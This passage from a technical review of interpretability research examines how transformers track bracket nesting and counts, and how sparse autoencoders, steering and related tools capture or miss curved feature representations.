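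Some components can't raise the score for one number of closing parentheses without also raising it for another. For example, one CodeLlama neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient that depends on the input. The vector raises the score of `)` when the coefficient is negative, and of both `))))` and `)))` when it is positive. The model gets the answer wrong when the combined effect of unreliable components outweighs that of reliable ones.

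Rai and colleagues' repair method, RASTEER, ranks the heads by reliability and multiplies the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to nearly 100% on both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads, the method worked for every model except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Strengthening 20 heads barely changed CodeLlama's general coding score, from 30.5% to 29.9%, and raised Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

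The repair adds no new computation, so GPT-2 XL must already have had information that distinguishes the four cases, even though it always answered two of them wrong. But this information need not be a bracket count. Prompts that need the same number of parentheses differ only in the three-digit number to print, and longer prompts always need more parentheses, so a head could rely on the length of the prompt or the number of times `str` occurs. No bracket closes before the answer, so the model never has to subtract. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

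The results suggest that several mechanisms contribute to the choice. CodeLlama's best head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. This resembles looking up open brackets in the text, but a stack would give the most recent one. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy close to 100%. Given this redundancy, removing a single head or direction from such a model could have little effect even if the model uses it.

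### Limits on nesting depth

Deep nesting can be difficult for transformers even in short texts. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and compared its predictions with the true probabilities of the next token. Its error stayed low after many shallow groups such as `(a)(a)(a)`, but grew as more brackets were left open. Adding completed groups before the open brackets made little difference. The deep strings were also rare in training. Schulz and colleagues suspect that training caused the errors, because they expect that suitable weights exist.

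They also gave arithmetic expressions to GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model from 2025 that answers without extended reasoning. It solved all five long, shallow expressions but only two of the five nested seven levels deep. With so few examples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in twelve. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before answering, solved them all, though Schulz and colleagues note that it may have used a calculator.

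Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, separated depth from length more carefully. They trained 120 small transformers on bracketed plans, each 194 tokens long, with eight types of bracket. The models had to give the type of every closing bracket. The table shows the greatest depth the models solved at least half the time.

| Greatest depth in training | Greatest depth solved |
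|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

The ranges leave out a few runs that hadn't learned their training depths. Varying the number of layers from 2 to 12 made no systematic difference. This is evidence against the paper's theoretical assumption that the number of layers limits the depth one pass can resolve. It fits Yao and colleagues' construction, which needs only two layers for any fixed maximum depth. If pretrained models behave the same way, the depth they can handle should depend heavily on how deeply their training text is nested.

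Zhang and colleagues then tested eleven open language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on nested function calls. Each prompt defined a chain of short Python functions. The innermost added 1, 2 or 3 to its input, and each of the others called the next function in the chain and added 1, 2 or 3 to its result. For example, if `a` adds 1 to its input, `b` adds 3 to the result of `a`, and `c` adds 2 to the result of `b`, then `c(4)` is 10. The model had to give the value of the outermost call without writing intermediate steps. Extra comment lines kept all prompts the same length. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% with one function, at most 52% with four, and at most 15% with eight.

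Keeping track of the open calls was probably not the main difficulty, because listing the chain of calls in the prompt changed average accuracy by at most 9 percentage points. Even with this list, the models had to find each constant and add them all up in a few passes. These results are therefore better evidence of a limit on how much the models can compute without writing out steps than of a missing stack.

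Splitting the task helped much more. A program kept track of the nesting and gave the model one function at a time, starting with the innermost and putting each result into the next prompt. With eight functions, accuracy rose from 1–15% to 43–99% in eight of the models. In the other three, all from the OLMo-2 family, it rose only slightly, from at most 3% to 4–6%.

### Keeping the stack in written reasoning

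A model can do something similar for itself by writing intermediate steps before its answer. For `([{}`, it could write the open brackets after each token: `(`, `([`, `([{`, `([`. Each entry copies the previous one and adds or removes one bracket at the end. To choose the next closing bracket, the model only has to attend to the last bracket of the latest entry, without computing the depth or searching the original string for unclosed brackets.

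Writing the stack out lets it grow with the output instead of having to fit into one residual vector. However, the output becomes long, because each entry is as long as the current depth. A string of 500 brackets with an average depth of 10 would take about 5,000 brackets of written stack. Writing only the depth next to each bracket is shorter. The model still has to look up the latest opening bracket with the right number, but it no longer has to recompute the depth from the whole prefix.

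Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models. Without written reasoning, all five failed every Dyck task with 128 bracket pairs, including those with a maximum depth of four. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the study's other tasks at the largest size, but it still did not solve the Dyck tasks.

Altabaa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably failed because of the answer format. As in their tests of small transformers, an answer counted as wrong if any one set of legal next tokens was wrong, and a string of 128 pairs requires 257 sets. The failure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 cannot match brackets.

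Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, used a simpler format, asking five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters whether strings of 2 to 500 brackets of three types were correctly nested. Although the models could write up to 75,000 tokens, accuracy fell steeply with length. On long strings, the larger models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the smaller ones often gave no answer.

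The task didn't require a stack. Laber and colleagues made the incorrect strings by deleting one bracket from a correct string, so only the incorrect strings had an odd length and unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Counting the symbols would have been enough to identify them. The models don't seem to have used this shortcut. Almost all answers from the larger models contained the word "stack", and the answers that the researchers inspected also suggested a stack-based method.

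A model can choose the right method and still make mistakes carrying it out. Laber and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially with length, as it would if every bracket carried the same risk of error. In their better-fitting statistical model, the scale of this decline was between 27 and 45 brackets at the recommended sampling setting, and larger language models showed no clear improvement. A scale of 40 would mean about one error per 40 brackets, which makes a correct trace of 500 brackets very unlikely. The tested models were distilled, meaning they were smaller models trained to imitate a much larger one, and the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 may be far more reliable.

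The models probably didn't write out the full stack for every bracket. When the string was twice as long, their correct answers were only about 1.5 times as long, whereas a complete trace would be at least twice as long. Part of the difference may come from counting only correct answers, since many of those on long strings could be lucky guesses after incomplete reasoning. But a model that skips written steps has to work them out internally, which written reasoning was meant to avoid.

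## What this means for tools that look for one-dimensional features

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a quantity such as nesting depth and then looked for it in a model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used when researchers don't know in advance what a model represents. An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, so a count that lies on a curve may not show up in a recognisable form.

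### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few dictionary directions:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,\quad \lVert d_j \rVert = 1.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, or atom, and the coefficient $z_j$ is its strength. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with either a penalty on activity or a fixed limit on the number of active atoms.

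One atom can rebuild every point on a ray from the origin, so a single atom is enough for a feature that varies only in strength. A curve that bends away from the ray needs several atoms, and there is more than one way to divide it among them.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compare these ways in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, assuming that each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds:

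$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds that matter for the current input, and $f_i(m_i)$ is a point on manifold i. If every manifold is a ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole manifold, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
- In tiling, each atom covers one stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call the cleanest form, with hardly any overlap, shattering.
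- In dilution, many redundant atoms with overlapping stretches are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

They also prove a condition for capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and k atoms span exactly that subspace. Let μ be the size of the largest dot product between any two atoms in the dictionary, ignoring its sign. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

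and the reconstruction error is small, then those k atoms alone rebuild the manifold with an error of similar size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count needs six dimensions, so μ would have to be below 1/11. Every pair of atoms would have to be within about five degrees of a right angle.

This condition rules out most tiling. Any seven directions in six dimensions include two whose dot product is at least 1/6 in absolute value, so a dictionary that meets the condition can have at most six atoms in the subspace. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that can use negative coefficients. With nonnegative coefficients, reaching every direction in six dimensions takes at least seven atoms, which is more than the condition allows. The theorem therefore describes a case in which capture works, but gives little reason to expect training to produce it.

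### A count of 50 under each outcome

A toy version of the character count shows what the three outcomes mean in practice. Place count c at the angle φ = 2c degrees on the six-dimensional curve

$$v(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi,\ \cos2\varphi,\ \sin2\varphi,\ \cos3\varphi,\ \sin3\varphi\big),$$

for counts from 1 to 150. After an edit, take the encoded count to be the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the edited vector.

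In the capture example, each coordinate has two atoms, one for positive values and one for negative values. In the tiling example, 15 atoms point at the counts 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 145. In the dilution example, there is an atom every 2.5 counts, and the eight nearest the current count are equally active. The table shows how changing a single active atom affects a count of 50.

| Outcome | Atoms for the curve | Active at 50 | Atom changed | Count after switching it off | Count after amplifying it tenfold |
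|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 12 | 6 | negative values of sin 3φ | 55 | 46 |
| Tiling | 15 | 2 | the one at 55 | 45, at half strength | 54 |
| Dilution | 60 | 8 | the one near 59 | 49 | 55 |

Under capture, the atom has no meaning of its own. Switching it off raises a count from 50 to 55, lowers a count from 40 to 35, and has no effect on a count of 20, where the atom is already inactive.

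Under tiling, the atom has an obvious label, "about 55 characters", but amplifying it can never raise the count above 55. Reaching 95 requires activating a different atom. If the original count of 50 stays in place as the new atom gets stronger, the encoded count first slides down to 45, then jumps to 100 without passing through the 70s, and settles towards 95.

Under dilution, switching off one atom changes the count by about one character. Haiku's count is uncertain by about five characters, so this ablation would probably show no effect even though the model uses the count.

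### Which outcome trained autoencoders reach

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known manifolds. They made 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and summed points from four at a time to get 128-dimensional activations. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms and limits of 3 to 25 active atoms. The SAEs shared atoms between unrelated manifolds at low limits, showed capture at intermediate limits, and showed dilution at high limits.

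They report the best capture with about four active atoms, but the atoms grouped most clearly with 8 to 16 active. The higher range is easier to explain because the manifolds have 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them takes ten or eleven atoms.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 atoms. For manifolds such as colours, temperatures and dates, they selected atoms one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving long after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's dimensions, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds. For calendar years, some atoms tracked the last digit and were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. None of the manifolds was nesting depth, and the closest to a count was sentence length.

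### When extra atoms go to one manifold

Tiling would be a bigger problem if it used up atoms that could have represented something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this happens. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature n atoms reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. Training then amounts to choosing the numbers of atoms $n_i$ that minimise

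$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, tiling common manifolds more finely reduces the loss more than finding rare features does, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms would find about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so many atoms that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

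β depends on the manifold's shape. SAEs trained on points from hollow spheres kept improving up to at least 10,000 atoms, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, improvement stopped at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, but leave open whether real SAEs tile manifolds heavily.

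Their estimate of α is uncertain too. They infer values of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often atoms activate in SAEs for Google's Gemma models, where frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which would favour finding new features. They also looked for atoms with nearly identical directions, which heavy tiling should produce. Some of the Gemma SAEs had 10 to 100 such atoms, but in the one they examined, each had a nearest neighbour that never activated.

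A character count may be closer to the hollow sphere, because it has a value but no intensity to vary its distance from the centre. Nesting depth is less of a problem, since eleven atoms can cover depths 0 to 10 with one atom each.

### Autoencoders trained on bracket models

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to reconstruct the first-layer output of small two-layer transformers for three languages: Dyck-2, arithmetic expressions with each operator before its operands, and a simple English grammar.

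For Dyck-2, one atom was active only above a certain depth, such as 11 when the average depth was 8.3. Other atoms matched brackets with their partners, mostly at shallow depths. The value of each of these atoms at an opening bracket determined its value at the matching closing bracket.

For arithmetic, the model has to keep track of how many more expressions the string needs. An operator with three operands raises this number by two, and a digit lowers it by one. One atom was active exactly when the number was 1. Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished strings that needed 1, 2, 4 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the atom at zero or at its largest positive or negative value. The model still wrote the correct number of expressions every time.

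They conclude that the atom correlates with the counter but has no causal effect. This doesn't show that the model works without a counter. Other atoms may hold the same number, as in the dilution example, and the second layer can recount the tokens. As with a probe's direction, one would have to remove the atom and check whether a new probe can still read the number.

The SAEs also lost much of the information the models used. The table shows how often the models generated valid strings when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the original activations. Each list gives the averages for four ways of normalising the data.

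| Language | Original model | SAEs with a penalty on activity | SAEs with a limit on active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | over 99% | 0.01%, 0%, 0.01%, 0% | 49%, 3%, 50%, 0.1% |
| Arithmetic | over 99% | 33%, 7%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 99.9%, 69%, 99.8%, 0% |
| English | over 99% | 0.3%, 1%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 92%, 50%, 81%, 0.4% |

These averages include SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels, so the best individual SAE may have done better. Still, Dyck-2 was the hardest of the three languages to reconstruct in the best settings, although its strings use only brackets.

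Menon and colleagues then added a training term to encourage atoms with causal effects. The term blends the coefficients of two tokens and penalises the SAE if the model's outputs don't blend in the same proportion. In the English model, training with this term produced atoms for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected, although larger changes made the sentences ungrammatical. It produced no such atoms for Dyck-2 or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues suggest that the term favours features with nearly linear effects, while stacks and counters depend on attention, which is highly nonlinear.

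### Steering along a line or along a curve

Fixing an atom at a chosen value is one form of steering, which means editing activations to change what a model does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares steering along straight lines and along curves in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers averaged the activations for each weekday, month, letter or age, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved an activation along the curve, the prediction passed through neighbouring values in order. When they moved it along a straight line between two averages, the prediction jumped between values that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the expected answers.

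*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model that predicts numbers from a distribution. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions far from any distribution of the right width, while steering along the curve kept them closer to the target.

This is what we would expect from the toy count. But the weekday experiment edited layer 28 of 32, and earlier experiments by Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes only near the output. Curved steering also requires labelled examples of every value, so it can't replace a tool for finding unknown quantities.

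### Simplified models that fail on new structures

Low-rank projection and clustering may also miss something the model needs, because they keep only what explains most of the variation in a sample of activations. Friedman and colleagues tested this on transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10). They collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, then either projected them onto their main directions or replaced each with the nearest cluster centre. They ran these simplified models alongside the originals.

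Versions of the model simplified by clustering or projection matched the original well on familiar bracket structures and less well on new ones. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model got about 75% of the long-distance closing brackets right. A version reduced to eight dimensions failed on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled.

Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on the deeper strings. Explaining the original as if it used hard attention would therefore miss some of its errors.

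Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. After a head's queries and keys were reduced to fewer dimensions, the simplified model's predictions agreed with the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head that helps to copy earlier names reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because other features of real code indicate the bracket type.

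SAEs share this weakness because their objective also measures error by squared distance. If depth accounts for only 2% of the variance in the activations, an SAE can explain 95% of the variance and still lose depth completely.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If an SAE has split a manifold across many atoms, one remedy is to group the atoms that represent it. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this can fail, because the atoms that span a subspace may be nearly perpendicular, and atoms for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions.

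They instead use the Ising model from physics, which describes how often atoms are active together. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big),$$

where $b_i$ accounts for how often atom i is active overall and $J_{ij}$ for the direct connection between two atoms. Atoms that capture a manifold together have positive connections. Atoms that each cover a separate stretch have negative ones, because they are rarely active together. Either pattern identifies the group. Dilution produces a mixture of signs, which makes the group harder to find.

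Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on only nine atoms, the three best for each of the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds. The Ising connections and a simpler measure of how often atoms are active together separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction did not separate them. Applied to a full SAE without labels, the method recovered colours, temperatures and political bias, and found a new manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

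A dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million pairs, so the method needs a lot of data and computation. It also can't recover anything the SAE has lost. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of grouping as a workaround.

### Bilinear autoencoders and blocks of directions

Other remedies change the autoencoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, give each unit two directions, $l_j$ and $r_j$, and multiply the results:

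$$f_j(h) = (l_j \cdot h)(r_j \cdot h).$$

Sums of such products can describe many curved shapes. For example, two units can compute x² and y², whose sum is the same everywhere on a circle around the origin. But each unit gives the same value for $h$ and $-h$, so these units cannot distinguish opposite points on the circle.

Dooms and Gauderis use an autoencoder that rebuilds all pairwise products of the activation's coordinates. They look in its weights for groups of units that interact strongly to find manifolds. They inspected about 50 groups in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and about half had some nonlinear structure. One of these structures was an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

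Autoencoders trained from different random starting points were over 99% similar. This measure compares what the whole autoencoder computes, so it doesn't show that individual units are stable. The computation grows with the square of the number of units, though the method can avoid storing the much larger set of products. Dooms and Gauderis didn't test whether the model uses the manifolds and leave that to future work.

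Block-sparse featurizers stay closer to ordinary SAEs but replace single atoms with small groups of directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version in which an activation is

$$h \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ is a block of perpendicular directions and $z_g$ is a position within it. The method keeps the few blocks in which the activation has the largest component, and places no sparsity penalty on the coordinates inside a block. A whole circle of colours can then switch on as one unit. For the toy count, a block of six directions would be enough. Switching it off would remove the count, and changing the count would mean moving $z_g$ along the curve inside the block.

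Blocks of four directions would be too small for the six-dimensional count and would have to split it, while blocks of 20 would have room for unrelated features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks directions a block doesn't need, and proves under simplified conditions that training recovers the right subspace for a single feature. The blocks must still start out wide enough to hold the whole feature.

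In November 2026, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* extended the approach to image models by using objects to guide the training. Of four matched methods, it produced the groups with the most consistent meanings across images. This is some evidence that groups of directions can be easier to label, but images of objects are very different from counters and stacks.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

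SAE-like tools have helped researchers find curves. In Haiku, each crosscoder feature that Gurnee and colleagues found covered a limited range of counts. So a curve tiled by features like these can be easy to recognise if they are few and have clear ranges.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, since one can rebuild the activations from its coefficients. When they compared different SAEs for Llama, the individual atoms matched poorly, but the coefficients for a given manifold had very similar structures. Some of the apparent instability of SAEs may therefore come from SAEs dividing the same curve in different ways.

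How much of the geometry survives depends on the size of the reconstruction error. Suppose 15 atoms each covered a separate stretch of ten counts on the toy curve, with only one atom active at a time. On average, they would still reconstruct 95% of the vectors' squared length, but the reconstructions for counts 41 to 50 would all point in the same direction and differ only slightly in length. Bhalla and colleagues accepted SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, a threshold that allows losses of this kind.

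Separate atoms can also be the correct description. Prieto and colleagues point out that twelve separate features for the presence of words can form a circle of months because of how often the words occur together. One atom per month is then appropriate. In other networks, the circle comes from numbers used in a calculation, such as a sine and a cosine. When Prieto and colleagues kept only those numbers in a network that does modular addition, its accuracy was 94%. Removing only those numbers reduced it to 3%. To tell the two cases apart, they suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together.

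A model may give each bracket depth its own direction, in which case an SAE with one atom per depth has found the right units, or it may place the depths on a curve so that attention can compare them.

### Which tools fail under each view

| Where the model keeps the state | What can mislead | What works better |
|---|---|---|
| Along a single direction | an SAE atom that is active only above some depth, or a probe that works at only one string length | regression tested at several lengths, then ablation with a new probe |
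| On a curved manifold | a regression's single direction, and labels, ablation or steering based on one atom | average activations for each value, groups of atoms, or blocks of directions |
| In a nonlinear or distributed code | linear probes for the lower brackets, and labels based on whether an atom is active | probes that remove one bracket at a time, and edits to lower brackets |
| Only in the text | a search for the stack in the residual stream at one position | blocking attention, activation patching, and analysis of queries and keys |

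How hard a distributed code is for these tools to find depends on whether the code is linear. If each level of the stack has its own subspace, linear probes work, and an SAE could learn an atom for each combination of level and bracket type.

An onion code is harder for these tools. Suppose the newest bracket has strength 1, the one below it 0.4 and the one below that 0.16, and each bracket type uses the same direction at every level. For the stack `([(`, the atoms for round and square brackets have strengths 1.16 and 0.4. For `(([`, they have strengths 0.56 and 1. Both atoms are active in both cases, so a label such as "contains a round bracket" is correct but leaves out the order. Grouping directions into blocks doesn't solve this, because the order depends on the exact strengths, not on which subspace is active.

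If the stack exists only in the text, an SAE on the residual stream may still find features for depth, for the type of each bracket at its own position, and for the type of the stack top after attention has retrieved it. It would find no list of open brackets, but the same could happen if the model stored the list in an onion code and the SAE missed it. Blocking attention to the matching bracket helps distinguish these cases.
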